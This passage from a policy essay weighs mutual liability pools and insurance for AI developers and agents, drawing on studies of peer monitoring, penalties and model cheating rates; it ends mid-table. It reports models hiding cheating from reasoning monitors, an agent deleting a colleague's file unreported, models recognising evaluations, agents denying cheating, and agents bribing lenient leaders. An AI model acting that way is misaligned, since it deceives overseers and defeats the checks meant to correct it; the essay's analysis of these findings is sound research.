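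Competition among cyber insurers made it harder for them to inspect their customers. Lukasz Szpruch, who has studied the outcomes of cyber insurance, thinks companies often chose insurers that required less scrutiny (techUK, 2026). Insurers also tended to send lawyers before technical staff when a customer reported a breach. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain that these lawyers sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, in case someone uses it in a lawsuit. Without that record, the insurer can't learn which safeguards failed.

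Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still. Companies don't have to report most AI incidents, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report harms and to test and audit their systems.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, and insurers now agree on requiring certain protections, such as a second step when logging in. Trout also thinks that crude prices are better than none. If an insurer charged a company $100 a year for each agent it ran, doubling the number of agents would double the bill, which might discourage the company from expanding recklessly. However, making each agent safer would not lower the bill.

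Insurers may be able to price a risk even when there have been few accidents. By the 1970s, according to Trout, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time put the figure at once in 20,000 years.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different kinds of insurer in mind. Schwarcz and Wolff base their argument on commercial insurers that compete for many customers. If the law barred captive insurers, the members of a developers' mutual would have no less demanding insurer to switch to, and they could lend the mutual the experts that cyber insurers lacked. But all the members would gain from keeping evidence away from victims' lawyers. The mutual also wouldn't know which safeguards prevent a type of catastrophe that has never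 happened.

Afroze's pools are more like cyber insurers. They would cover many companies with very different systems, so their managers might also rely on questionnaires. Companies would have to join the single pool for their sector, which would at least stop them from shopping around for the most lenient one.

Reporting rules would help under either approach. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to collect data on incidents so that governments and insurers can measure the risks. Trout supports similar rules because they make it harder for companies to hide damaging facts.

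### When rivals inspect one another

A handful of expert developers with a lot at stake should monitor one another better than hundreds of operators would, but a developer can also gain from a rival's trouble. In the earlier example, a precaution by one developer saves each of its peers $7.5 million a year. If delaying that developer's next model by a month would bring a peer $50 million in extra sales, the peer would have a reason to complain even when it saw no danger. The five developers might also find it more profitable to leave one another alone. Someone without a competing product would have to judge whether a complaint was justified.

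A mutual that insured the whole industry could also lower its costs without making anything safer. In negligence cases, courts often judge a company against others in its industry. If every developer did little testing, a victim would find it hard to show that one of them had been careless. Trout recognises this danger and prefers no-fault liability, under which a developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence liability for those who build and release AI models, and the danger would remain under his approach.

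Standards can also be too strict. Established developers could require tests so expensive that a new company couldn't afford to join, and under Trout's rules a leading developer without insurance might have to stop work. Competition authorities would have to distinguish a safety rule from an agreement to keep out rivals.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies agree to limits on developing more powerful models (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*). A mutual liability pool could impose a similar limit as a condition of cover. The limit might prevent a disaster, but it would also save the members the expense of competing with one another.

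Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably survive under the American "rule of reason", by which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Friedman still suggests writing an exemption into the law that creates the scheme, to remove any doubt. Afroze wants qualified immunity for the pools because their members would set prices and safety standards together.

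Trout points out that the McCarran-Ferguson Act already shields insurers from much of federal competition law. The Act does not protect boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer, and would probably need published entry standards that it applied to everyone. The protection is for insurance, so it might not extend to an agreement about when to release a model.

The shipowners' clubs, whose agreement shares large claims and restricts price competition, show how a regulator might treat such a pool. Afroze writes that the clubs have long been protected from competition law, but in Europe they have repeatedly had to justify their arrangements. The European Commission exempted the agreement in 1985. In 1999, it accepted the sharing of claims because no club could offer such high cover alone. It exempted the pricing restrictions again only after the clubs had left more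 room to compete on running costs. The Commission opened another investigation in 2010 and closed it in 2012 without finding a breach.

A developers' mutual might pass a similar test if ordinary insurers couldn't supply much more than $500 million of cover. Afroze's sector pools could find it harder to pass, because each would pay only the first $50 million of a claim on its own, and AIUC already offers that much cover to a single customer.

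A mutual could reduce the risk of collusion by letting only its own staff see a developer's plans and test results. The other members would learn the developer's risk rating and what it had to fix. But this would also end most of the direct monitoring between rivals that Friedman hopes for. Members would instead pay for inspections by people with no competing product.

### How the White House auditors differ from a pool

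Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to a different kind of check. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, they are to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

If an auditor approves a dangerous system, neither it nor the other five companies have to pay the victims, though the auditor may be strict to protect its reputation. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to a related proposal for independent verifiers. It contrasts those verifiers with American car insurers, which fund a body that rates car safety and want its ratings to be accurate because they pay for the crashes. The shipowners' clubs do their own surveys for a similar reason.

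An industry regulator is another alternative to a pool. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent body that would vet AI models with advice from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Such a body could inspect every developer without making developers share one another's losses. This would avoid the moral hazard of a pool, but developers would have less financial reason to report what they knew about one another.

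Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside investors, who lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could cover extreme AI risks and push developers towards stricter safety standards. The investors would have a reason to demand good information, but they would know less about AI than rival developers do.

A mutual could still use the White House auditors. It could require access to their audits as a condition of insurance, as NEIL did with nuclear inspection reports, and charge more or refuse cover when an audit was bad.

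## Would AI agents monitor one another if they shared penalties?

AI agents can be good at spotting one another's misconduct, but there is little evidence that a shared penalty would make them look for it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares shared with individual penalties among AI agents. In the closest experiments, an agent's model and instructions seem to matter more than what it stands to lose.

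### What can an agent lose?

A purchasing agent may control a wallet holding $5,000, but the money belongs to its operator. If a pool takes the money as a penalty, the operator is poorer and the agent has less to spend on its next task. A penalty can still affect the agent's behavior in three ways.

The simplest way for shared penalties to lead to monitoring is through the operator. A company that has to pay for other pool members' failures could instruct its purchasing agent to check the agents it trades with and report anything suspicious. The agent then monitors because it was instructed to, so the penalty only has to matter to the company.

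Alternatively, the agent could hold a deposit that it needs in order to work. If its goal is to earn as much as possible for its operator, losing the deposit would make that harder. This works only if the agent plans far enough ahead to take the deposit into account.

A developer could also train the model to avoid penalties, but the model might learn to avoid getting caught instead. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier research in which a monitor checked a model's reasoning for signs of cheating on coding tasks. When researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. A model trained to avoid shared penalties might learn to hide its peers' misconduct as well as its own.

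### How insured agents would work

*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes a detailed scheme based on deposits. A service agent works for a user. An insurer, which may itself be an agent, puts up a stake on the service agent's behalf and charges it a premium. The service agent may also leave a smaller deposit with the insurer, which works like a retention.

A user who suffers a loss files a claim with evidence and a small bond. The insurer inspects the agent's private logs, then pays or refuses. If it refuses, the user can take the dispute to a verifier, and both sides put up a further bond. The loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee. If the user wins, compensation comes from the insurer's stake and possibly the agent's deposit.

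Hu and Chen prove that the agent will behave honestly if its own deposit plus the value of its future business exceeds what it would gain from misconduct. Suppose cheating a user would gain an agent $10,000 but lose it $9,000 of future business. A deposit of just over $1,000 would then deter the agent. The insurer's much larger stake ensures that the victim gets paid, but it isn't part of this condition. It affects the agent only indirectly, if the insurer protects its money by demanding a larger deposit or refusing to cover the agent again.

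The proof miscalculates the user's payoffs. It counts the user's loss twice and charges the verifier's fee to the winner, although the loser pays it under the rules. Suppose the user has lost $1,000, the bond is $200 and the fee is $2,000. Under the paper's condition, the user should go to the verifier because twice the loss plus the bond is $2,200, more than the fee. But a winner who had to pay the fee would spend $2,000 to collect $1,200. If the loser pays, the user gains $1,200 by going to the verifier, so the conclusion still holds and the condition is unnecessary.

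The conclusion also depends on the verifier never making mistakes. In the same example, a user who wrongly loses a valid claim is $2,200 worse off than one who drops it. If the verifier rejected more than about 35 percent of valid claims, users would do better to drop them, and insurers could safely refuse to pay. The proof also assumes that everyone is rational and indifferent to risk, that users notice their losses, and that the insurer's stake always covers the loss.

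The insurer in this scheme is an outsider. Hu and Chen expect insurers to vet agents and monitor them continuously because the insurers' own money is at risk, but in the formal model an insurer looks at the logs only after a claim and has no opportunity to prevent harm.

In a mutual version, the other agents' deposits would be at stake. Suppose 20 agents each deposit $1,000 and one causes a $20,000 loss. All 20 lose their deposits. A single insurer covering the $19,000 beyond the responsible agent's deposit would have 19 times as much financial reason as any one peer to prevent the loss. The claim would also leave the pool with nothing to pay the next one.

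### Returning under a new name

A company that cheats its customers can't easily shed its reputation, but an agent may be able to abandon a bad record and open a new account within minutes. The threat of losing future business would then do little to deter it from cheating.

For the example agent that could gain $10,000 by cheating, the table shows the deposit above which it would make more money by being honest. This depends on how often victims can prove misconduct and whether the agent can start again under a new name. After proven misconduct, the agent would lose $9,000 of business if it kept its old name, but a new name costs only $500.

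| | Victims always prove misconduct | Victims prove it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must keep its name | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| The agent can return under a new name | $9,500 | $19,500 |

If new names are easy to get, almost all of the incentive to monitor has to come from the deposit. Large deposits would keep out small operators, much as expensive safety tests could keep out new developers.

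The pool could instead hold the operator responsible for every agent it runs. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes insurance terms for operators that try to cheat. Suppose an insurer charges $1,000 to cover an agent that can spend $100,000, but $20,000 to cover one that can spend $1 million. An operator could split its business among ten small agents and pay $10,000. Under Chen's terms, the insurer adds up the risk from all the operator's agents and charges $20,000.

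The terms also penalise an operator that names a reliable model in its contract but runs a different one. However, the proofs assume that the insurer can tell which agents an operator controls. A pool whose members are registered companies could check this more easily than an open network where anyone can create an agent.

Even an accurate record can make an agent look safer than it is. In tests that Chen cites, one model produced invalid commands about 36 percent of the time. A pool that counted only harmful actions might rate that model as safe because so many of its commands failed.

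### Paying agents for what they find

A pool can also reward the agents that catch misconduct. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes such a system for networks where fines don't work because a violator can leave and return under a new name.

In one example, agents spend a token for each post they publish on a shared website, and agents that are short of tokens volunteer to check other agents' posts. A checker earns tokens only if it finds a prohibited post. Newcomers start with none, so an agent gains nothing by spending its tokens, leaving and rejoining.

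If agents break the rules only by accident, the system can in theory catch every violation. For example, if one post in five is prohibited, a reward of five tokens per discovery gives checkers an average of one token per check, which is enough to keep them volunteering.

Perfect enforcement is impossible when agents break the rules on purpose. If checkers caught every violation, no agent would attempt one. Checkers would then find nothing and earn nothing, so they would stop looking. Breaking the rules would then become profitable again.

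Alechina and colleagues avoid this problem by tolerating a few violations. Suppose a prohibited post is worth twice as much to an agent as an acceptable one, and the designer will accept one violation in 100 posts. The system checks a random half of the posts, so an agent gains nothing on average by breaking the rules. It pays the checker 100 tokens for each violation found, so checking a post still earns one token on average. In simulations, the token supply stayed stable with as few as 1,000 agents.

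A liability pool could use rewards like these to pay for reports of excessive permissions or near misses. The checker would keep the whole reward, whereas each member gets only a small share of the benefit when a peer avoids a loss. The pool could also plant harmless test violations, so checkers would have something to find even when every member behaved well. But the theory assumes that a check always reveals a violation, that anyone can confirm the evidence at almost no cost, and that agents value tokens because they need them.

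### Do today's agents respond to penalties?

These designs rely on agents weighing gains against losses, which current agents often don't seem to do. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a shared penalty. Six agents started with 40 units each and could pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund ended below 120 units, a catastrophe might destroy everything they had left. Each agent's fair share was 20 units.

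The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models and varied the chance of catastrophe from zero to 100%. The group does best if it contributes nothing when the chance is below one-half and exactly 120 in total when it is higher. Four of the five models contributed roughly their fair share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when they had no reason to.

Several models could work out which strategy paid better, yet they hardly changed their contributions. When the researchers told agents that only their own payoff mattered, just one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, moved from paying little at low risk to paying its fair share at high risk. If agents in a liability pool behaved similarly, many would cooperate without a penalty, but raising the penalty would do little to make them more careful. After each round, the agents saw what every other agent had paid but could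 not punish anyone.

People contribute much more to a common fund when they can punish those who don't. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared human results with those of small, older Qwen 2.5 models in a game where each player received 20 tokens a round. The chance to punish raised people's contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the models'. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) found that people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model tested did the opposite. Developers have since released better models than those used in either experiment.

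*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where ten agents running on a Grok model could work, vote, and steal from or intimidate one another. In one of the paper's four studies, any agent could report a crime from anywhere in town, and a proven report led to an immediate penalty. After 49 of the 57 penalties, the punished agent committed another crime, typically within an hour of simulated time.

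One agent, Anchor, received 54 of those penalties. It was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", so it was unusually hard to deter. The penalty was also too small. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating another and lost 210 if a report was proven, but the others reported only about a third of crimes. The expected penalty was therefore about 70 points at most, so even an agent trying only to maximize its points would have carried on.

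Changing the rewards had no clear effect either. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues made influence worthless in some earlier runs, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. But the agents other than Anchor committed 11 crimes under a rule that every report would be proven, compared with 28 when proof was uncertain, so some of them may have responded to the threat of punishment.

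Agents respond to fines in some settings. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 games in which five agents received ten points a round and could contribute to a fund that benefited everyone. One agent, the leader, could fine the other members, who could offer it payments. In games that also included a scripted cheat, GPT-5.6 Luna members that made an offer and were fined anyway contributed between 0.7 and 5.6 points more in the next round, depending on the set-up. These fines fell on individual agents, so the result doesn't show whether agents would respond to a penalty for somebody else's conduct.

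### Will agents report one another?

Some agents report their peers even when they have nothing to gain. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 420 teams of three agents coding tasks they couldn't complete honestly because one test contradicted the instructions. In a third of the teams, a scripted fourth member announced that it had cheated to pass its own tests.

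Agents mentioned the cheating in their final reports in 31 percent of cases when the researchers told them that a human auditor read the team's chat, and in 29 percent otherwise. Reporting varied far more between models, from about 87 to 97 percent of cases for Claude models to between 0 and 20 percent for the others. No agent shared a penalty or could earn a reward, so the experiment measured how inclined each model was to report without either incentive. With differences this large, an operator that wanted its agents to report misconduct might do better to change the model than the penalty.

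Warnings from honest agents can also limit the spread of cheating. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating spread from one planted cheat to 30 percent of agents within a few rounds when the honest agents kept quiet, but to only 12 percent when they posted warnings. Vaid had planted the honest agents and scripted their warnings, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would volunteer them.

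Detection alone was less effective. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the shared record went on to cheat, although nearly all the cheats in the record were labelled as rejected by the reviewer. A pool that let its members' agents study one another's violations might therefore spread the behaviour it was meant to stop. It could reduce this risk by sending the details only to the agents that needed them.

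Agents that report others can also face retaliation. In the study where agents could report crimes from anywhere in the simulated town, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. A supplier's agent could similarly respond to a company's complaint by delaying orders or raising prices. An operator would probably notice such losses before the benefits of a safer pool, and might tell its agent to stop reporting.

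### Who checks the agent in charge?

The failed human pools often had nobody to check the manager, and a pool run by an AI agent could have the same problem. In Baltaji and Varshney's games, GPT-5.6 Luna leaders were lenient towards members that offered them payments. Leaders told to maximise only their own earnings fined members that contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points if the members offered no payment and 1.8 points if they did. Leaders told to put the group first also fined such members less if they offered a payment, by an average of 0.7 points rather than 2.3.

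Members running Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered payments, and leaders running the same model mostly punished those that did. But these leaders sometimes fined members so heavily that the whole group ended up poorer, so a monitor can do harm by being too strict as well as by being corrupt.

Baltaji and Varshney then tested whether showing everyone the contributions, offers and fines helped. Disclosure raised the group's earnings in one of six combinations of model and instructions, lowered them in one and made no clear difference in four. When the group included a scripted member that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point a round, disclosure lowered earnings in five of the six combinations, by 4.5 to 15.2 percent.

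With GPT-5.6 Luna, members seem to have learned from the disclosures that paying leaders worked. Their offers to leaders rose at least ninefold, and their contributions fell sharply under most leaders. They could see the leader's favouritism but had no power to replace the leader or overturn a fine. Disclosure might work better in a pool whose members had those powers.

In the paper's last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the simulated town's agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the system that judged crimes. When that organisation cheated, it allowed 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints about them, and convicted innocent agents on all 55 of its false reports. The other organisations' agents kept filing complaints, but none proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it.

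### Giving agents the power to stop one another

The same cheating failed when every organisation checked each action for itself and could refuse it. No crimes or false convictions occurred in ten runs, which follows from the design because agents can't commit a crime that the system blocks. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the record system that made the checks, and they didn't test whether agents could attack it.

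Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, study this kind of power mathematically. They hold an agent responsible for a harm if, at some point, it could have prevented the harm no matter what the others did. A system has "k-oversight" if at least k agents are responsible for every possible harm.

Suppose a payment needs approval from three agents in turn. Any of them can stop it by refusing, so if a harmful payment goes through, all three are responsible and the system has 3-oversight. If only two approvals are needed and the first two agents approve a harmful payment, the first couldn't have guaranteed to stop it, because the other two might have approved it. The second couldn't have either, because the third might have approved it. Under the definition, a majority vote can therefore leave no agent responsible for a harmful payment, which can't happen when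 each agent has a veto.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions among agents achieves k-oversight, then k agents are enough to achieve it. They also give an efficient method for finding such a division. A system with 3-oversight is protected against two colluding agents, because a third can still prevent the harm.

The theorem covers only what agents can do, so all three agents in the example might still approve the payment without looking at it. But if a pool required peers' approval, as Fischer's lending experiment did, it could later examine each approver's decision. Requiring approval would also cause delays, and overcautious agents would refuse some honest payments.

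### Fast checks, shared blind spots and private logs

The best argument for using agents as monitors is that they can read thousands of log entries quickly and cheaply. In the earlier pool of twenty companies, no single company would pay $15,000 to check a peer, because the check would save it only $10,000. If an agent could do the same check for $1,000, a company would gain by paying for it, even in a pool of almost 200 companies.

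The companies would also be less likely to leave the checking to one another. If each decided independently and at random whether to check a given peer in the pool of twenty, that peer would go unchecked about 9 percent of the time. But cheap agents also make a shared inspector cheaper. It could check all twenty companies once for $20,000 instead of $300,000, and several members wouldn't pay for the same check.

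Adding agents doesn't always improve monitoring. Suppose an agent misses one dangerous action in ten. Two agents that make unrelated mistakes would together miss one in 100, but two copies of the same model that fail on the same cases would still miss one in ten. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which agents built on the same model tended to repeat one another's poor decisions. A pool could have different models check one another, although the reporting experiment suggests that some would rarely report problems. Agents may also shield one another from penalties.

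Monitors also need to see information that operators want to keep private. A purchasing agent's log may show what its company pays and which suppliers it is about to drop. Hu and Chen suggest keeping logs inside secure hardware and giving the insurer special access, but they acknowledge that such hardware can leak. In the shared record that Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested, every party holds a copy of every entry, including any private information in it.

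Hu and Chen also suggest audits that reveal only what a claim requires. A mutual could go further and run a checking agent inside each member's systems. The agent would disclose nothing except a warning when it found a problem. Like a developer's test results, the warning would probably have to go to the pool's staff and not to rivals. Members would still be paying an inspector to watch their peers, although the inspector would be an agent.

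## Could an AI pool survive correlated failures and the loss of its safest members?

A pool of twenty companies can pay for accidents that happen separately, but a fault in an AI model its members share could ruin it. Suppose each company has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. The pool pays $10 million a year on average, or $500,000 per member. If the losses are independent, a $30 million fund ($1.5 million from each member) covers every claim in about 98 percent of years.

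Now suppose all twenty run their agents on the same model and always fail together. Each member's average annual cost is still $500,000, but the pool pays nothing in 95 percent of years and owes $200 million in the other 5 percent. Each member's share is then $10 million, the same as it would have owed alone, so pooling has not spread the risk.

A solvent member could do worse than it would have alone. After the fund pays out its $30 million, the members still owe $170 million, or $8.5 million each. If five of them can't pay, the other fifteen owe about $11.3 million each, on top of the $1.5 million they had already put in. A shared failure makes such defaults more likely because every member loses the use of its agents when payment is due.

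Most pools would fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a fault in the model hits every company, and the rest of each company's 5 percent risk comes from its own mistakes. The $30 million fund still covers every claim in about 98 percent of years, so the pool looks as safe as before. When claims from separate accidents exceed the fund, the shortfall is usually $10 million, but the shared fault leaves a shortfall of $170 million. The pool also has about an 82 percent chance of getting through its first twenty years without a shared failure, so its members probably wouldn't see the danger in its claims record.

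### How many companies depend on the same model?

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They consider dependence on a few models the only threat on their list that poses a new problem for insurance theory. They found no product that publicly offered cover for the combined losses when one model's failure hits many policyholders. Hurricanes also cause many claims at once, but insurers can see them come ashore and measure their strength by wind speed, which has no obvious equivalent for a faulty model update.

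Leung and colleagues give no figures for market concentration, but Trout and colleagues estimate that three developers account for over 80 percent of business use. If a pool of twenty matched the market, about sixteen members would use those developers' models, so one developer would supply at least six of them. If six members failed together, they would owe $60 million, twice what the fund holds.

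A fault needn't affect every customer, however. One that appears only when an agent reads scanned invoices might affect two members of the pool, and the fund could pay their $20 million. Developers also sell several models, which may not share faults. CSIS points to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty update to ordinary security software disrupted many companies at once, but AI has not yet caused an insurance loss like that. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS cites as sceptics, expect worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated or unwarranted.

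Peer monitoring can do little to prevent a fault in a shared model, because the companies that deploy the model don't control how its developer builds it. Nineteen members could inspect the twentieth's permissions and records perfectly and still fail alongside it. But members could reduce the damage. A company that requires human approval for payments above $50,000 will lose less from the same fault than one whose agent can spend freely. Members of an operators' pool would therefore do better to check what each agent could do if its model went wrong than to judge the model.

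In a pool of developers, if the law made the developer pay, a fault that caused losses for thousands of operators would lead to one very large claim against a single member. That member would also control the cause of the fault, so it would be useful for the other members to inspect its work, although they might not be able to afford the claim.

### Why the safest members would leave

A pool can also fail without any shared fault, if its price drives away its safest members. Suppose ten of the twenty companies each have expected losses of $200,000 a year and the other ten $800,000. A pool that charges everyone the same must charge the average, $500,000. Each safer company then pays $300,000 more than its expected losses, and will leave if it can buy cover for less or would rather bear the risk itself. If all ten leave, the charge to each remaining company rises to $800,000.

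The remaining ten companies each bear a larger share of one another's losses, which gives them more reason to monitor. But the pool has lost the companies that knew how to run agents safely, and those still in it may not know what to look for.

Safe companies might stay in the pool if nobody else would insure them. Some shipowners on the Tyne seem to have stayed in their clubs because the alternatives cost much more. As more commercial insurers exclude AI from their policies, safe companies could have a similar reason to stay, but only until those insurers cover AI again and offer the pool's best members a discount.

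Charging each company for its own risk would remove safe companies' reason to leave, and even an imperfect test of risk could keep most of them. Suppose a test puts eight of the ten safe companies and two of the ten risky ones in a low-risk group. Expected losses then average $320,000 in that group and $680,000 in the other. If a safe company is willing to pay up to $350,000 for cover, the pool keeps eight safe companies that would have left under the flat call. The two safe companies in the wrong group would still leave, and the call on the eight risky ones there would rise to $800,000.

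### Can public tests set the price?

Some tests find very large differences between models. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

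Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the rates as 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a pool set its calls in proportion to these rates, a company using Gemini 3.8 Flash would pay nearly 80 times as much as one using GPT-6.2 Astra.

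The argument for using such scores is that small failures predict large ones, a view Cawley (2026) quotes in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic research from August, mentioned by InternetUA, gives this view some support. It found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

But a cheating rate leaves out how much each failure costs. CSIS notes that confidently false AI output has led to losses and claims ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than a billion. Suppose one agent cheats on 0.8 percent of its tasks and could lose up to $1 million each time, while another cheats on 18.6 percent but could lose only up to $10,000. If every instance of cheating cost the maximum, the first agent would lose an average of $8,000 per task and the second $1,860, so the agent that cheats far less would be over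 four times as expensive to insure.

Different tests can also rank developers differently. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on hacking tasks with strict rules about which systems they could access. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of attempts and the two Anthropic models in 7.8 and 9.1 percent. A pool that relied on these results would have charged OpenAI's customers more than Anthropic's, while one that relied on Gray Swan's December results would have done the opposite. The two tests used different models and tasks, so both could be accurate.

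AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear link between cheating and a model's capability, and concluded that training methods had a substantial influence. A new version could therefore behave very differently from the last. Gray Swan lists Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen under November 12 with a rate of 18.6 percent, and Gemini 4 Neon under November 18 with less than half that. If a pool set its calls once a year, a member could switch models the next week and keep paying calls based on the old model's risk.

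A model may also behave better in a test than at work. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra found that it showed more signs than earlier models of knowing when it was being evaluated (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A pool couldn't settle the matter by questioning the agents, because AISI found that models often didn't acknowledge their cheating when asked. Insurers can't run their own tests on some models. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that restricted access and outdated public tests leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

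Testing whether any score predicts claims requires claims data, which barely exist. Leung and colleagues report that the specialist insurers Armilla and AIUC have been selling cover for less than two policy years, and that no insurer in their study has published how its AI claims develop. Insurers' coverage is also evidently a poor guide to what goes wrong. Leung and colleagues cite their follow-up study of 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered gradual decline in a model's accuracy, which caused none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent cause.

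CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the system American pilots use to report near misses. The pilots' system removes names and gives people who file reports some protection from penalties. A pool could set up a smaller version for its own members, but twenty companies, each with a 5 percent yearly risk of a large claim, would produce only about ten such claims in a decade. That is too few to test a pricing formula for AI models that change every few months.

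### What happened when a simulated insurer got the risk wrong

One group of researchers has simulated how pricing mistakes affect an insurer of AI agents. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying agents and compensating users when they fail. (Two of the authors work for t54.ai, the company that publishes its code.)

Suppose a user wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The user puts the agent's $2 fee into escrow, an account that releases the money only if the agent does the job. An insurer, called the underwriter, charges the user 20 cents and requires the company providing the agent to deposit $1. If the agent loses the $10, the user gets $1 from the deposit and $9 from the underwriter.

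The simulation covered 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 percent. Users bought cover when the price looked lower than their expected loss. When the underwriter knew the true risk and charged exactly its expected payout, users insured about 45 percent of jobs and their total losses fell by 61 percent. When it doubled the price, they insured 13 percent of jobs and losses fell by 24 percent. The loss figures exclude premiums, so they overstate the benefit to users.

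At the lower price, the underwriter ended up $1,412 short, while a 10 percent margin left it with $3,419. Hua and colleagues conclude that an underwriter has to charge more than its expected payout. But charging exactly the expected payout should break even on average, so a shortfall in one run could be bad luck. A margin is still sensible because an insurer without reserves can't survive much bad luck.

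Underestimating risk did far more damage. When the underwriter failed to detect any risk, it charged nothing for cover, users opted into it for 82 percent of jobs, and the underwriter finished $67,483 in debt. Users' losses fell by as much as 91 percent when the underwriter badly underestimated risk, but the largest reductions were overstated because the simulation counted users as fully compensated even after the underwriter ran out of money. A pool that is growing quickly should therefore check whether its calls are too low, as those of New York's workers' compensation trusts were.

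In the simulation, the underwriter's demand for deposits stopped some risky jobs from going ahead, which reduced failures by 12 to 23 percent across the prices tested. The agents never became more careful. This is evidence that an insurer can screen out bad risks, but it doesn't show that insurance improves anyone's conduct or leads users to check on agents.

The simulation also treated every failure as independent. The average job involved about $112, so if a shared fault had made 200 insured jobs fail at once, the underwriter would have owed about $22,000 before deducting deposits. The most it had left at any of the prices tested was $9,431. So an underwriter could have estimated each separate risk accurately and still gone bankrupt.

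### Keeping the safe members in

The law could force companies to belong, as Friedman and Afroze propose. The ten safe companies could not then leave, but under a flat call they would still pay a combined $3 million a year towards the risky companies' losses. They might lobby to abolish the pool, or split up their businesses to stay below the size at which membership becomes compulsory. A compulsory pool can't easily expel members, so it would also need other penalties, such as fining them or shutting down their agents.

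Exit charges, like the shipowners' release calls, are a milder way to keep members. Suppose a safe AI operator pays an annual call of $500,000 but could buy outside cover for $250,000 a year. A release call of half its annual call would cancel out only the first year's saving. A charge large enough to hold the company for five years would have to exceed $1.25 million, and a safe company that read the contract carefully might never join.

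Calls based on risk address the cause of the problem, since a safe company that pays $200,000 has little reason to leave. Unlike compulsion or exit charges, they also reward members for taking care. But they require members to reveal which models they use and what their agents can do, and the pool has to keep its prices up to date.

Pricing based on each model's record could also make correlated losses worse. Suppose ten members use a model with a 4 percent yearly chance of a fault that hits all its users, and another ten use a model with a 6 percent chance. If a fault costs the pool $10 million per affected member, its expected losses are $10 million a year. If a discount persuades everyone to use the safer model, expected losses fall to $8 million, but the loss from a single fault doubles from $100 million to $200 million. The pool would have to add a surcharge for popular models, even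 though the members that switched had made their own agents safer.

### Spreading members across several models

The pool could instead limit how many members use the same model. The table assumes that every model has a 5 percent yearly chance of a fault that hits all its users, that the models fail independently, and that each affected member causes a $10 million loss.

| Models in use by the twenty members | Chance that at least one fails in a year | Pool's bill when one fails | Each member's share | Fund needed to cover at least 98% of years |
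|---|---|---|---|---|
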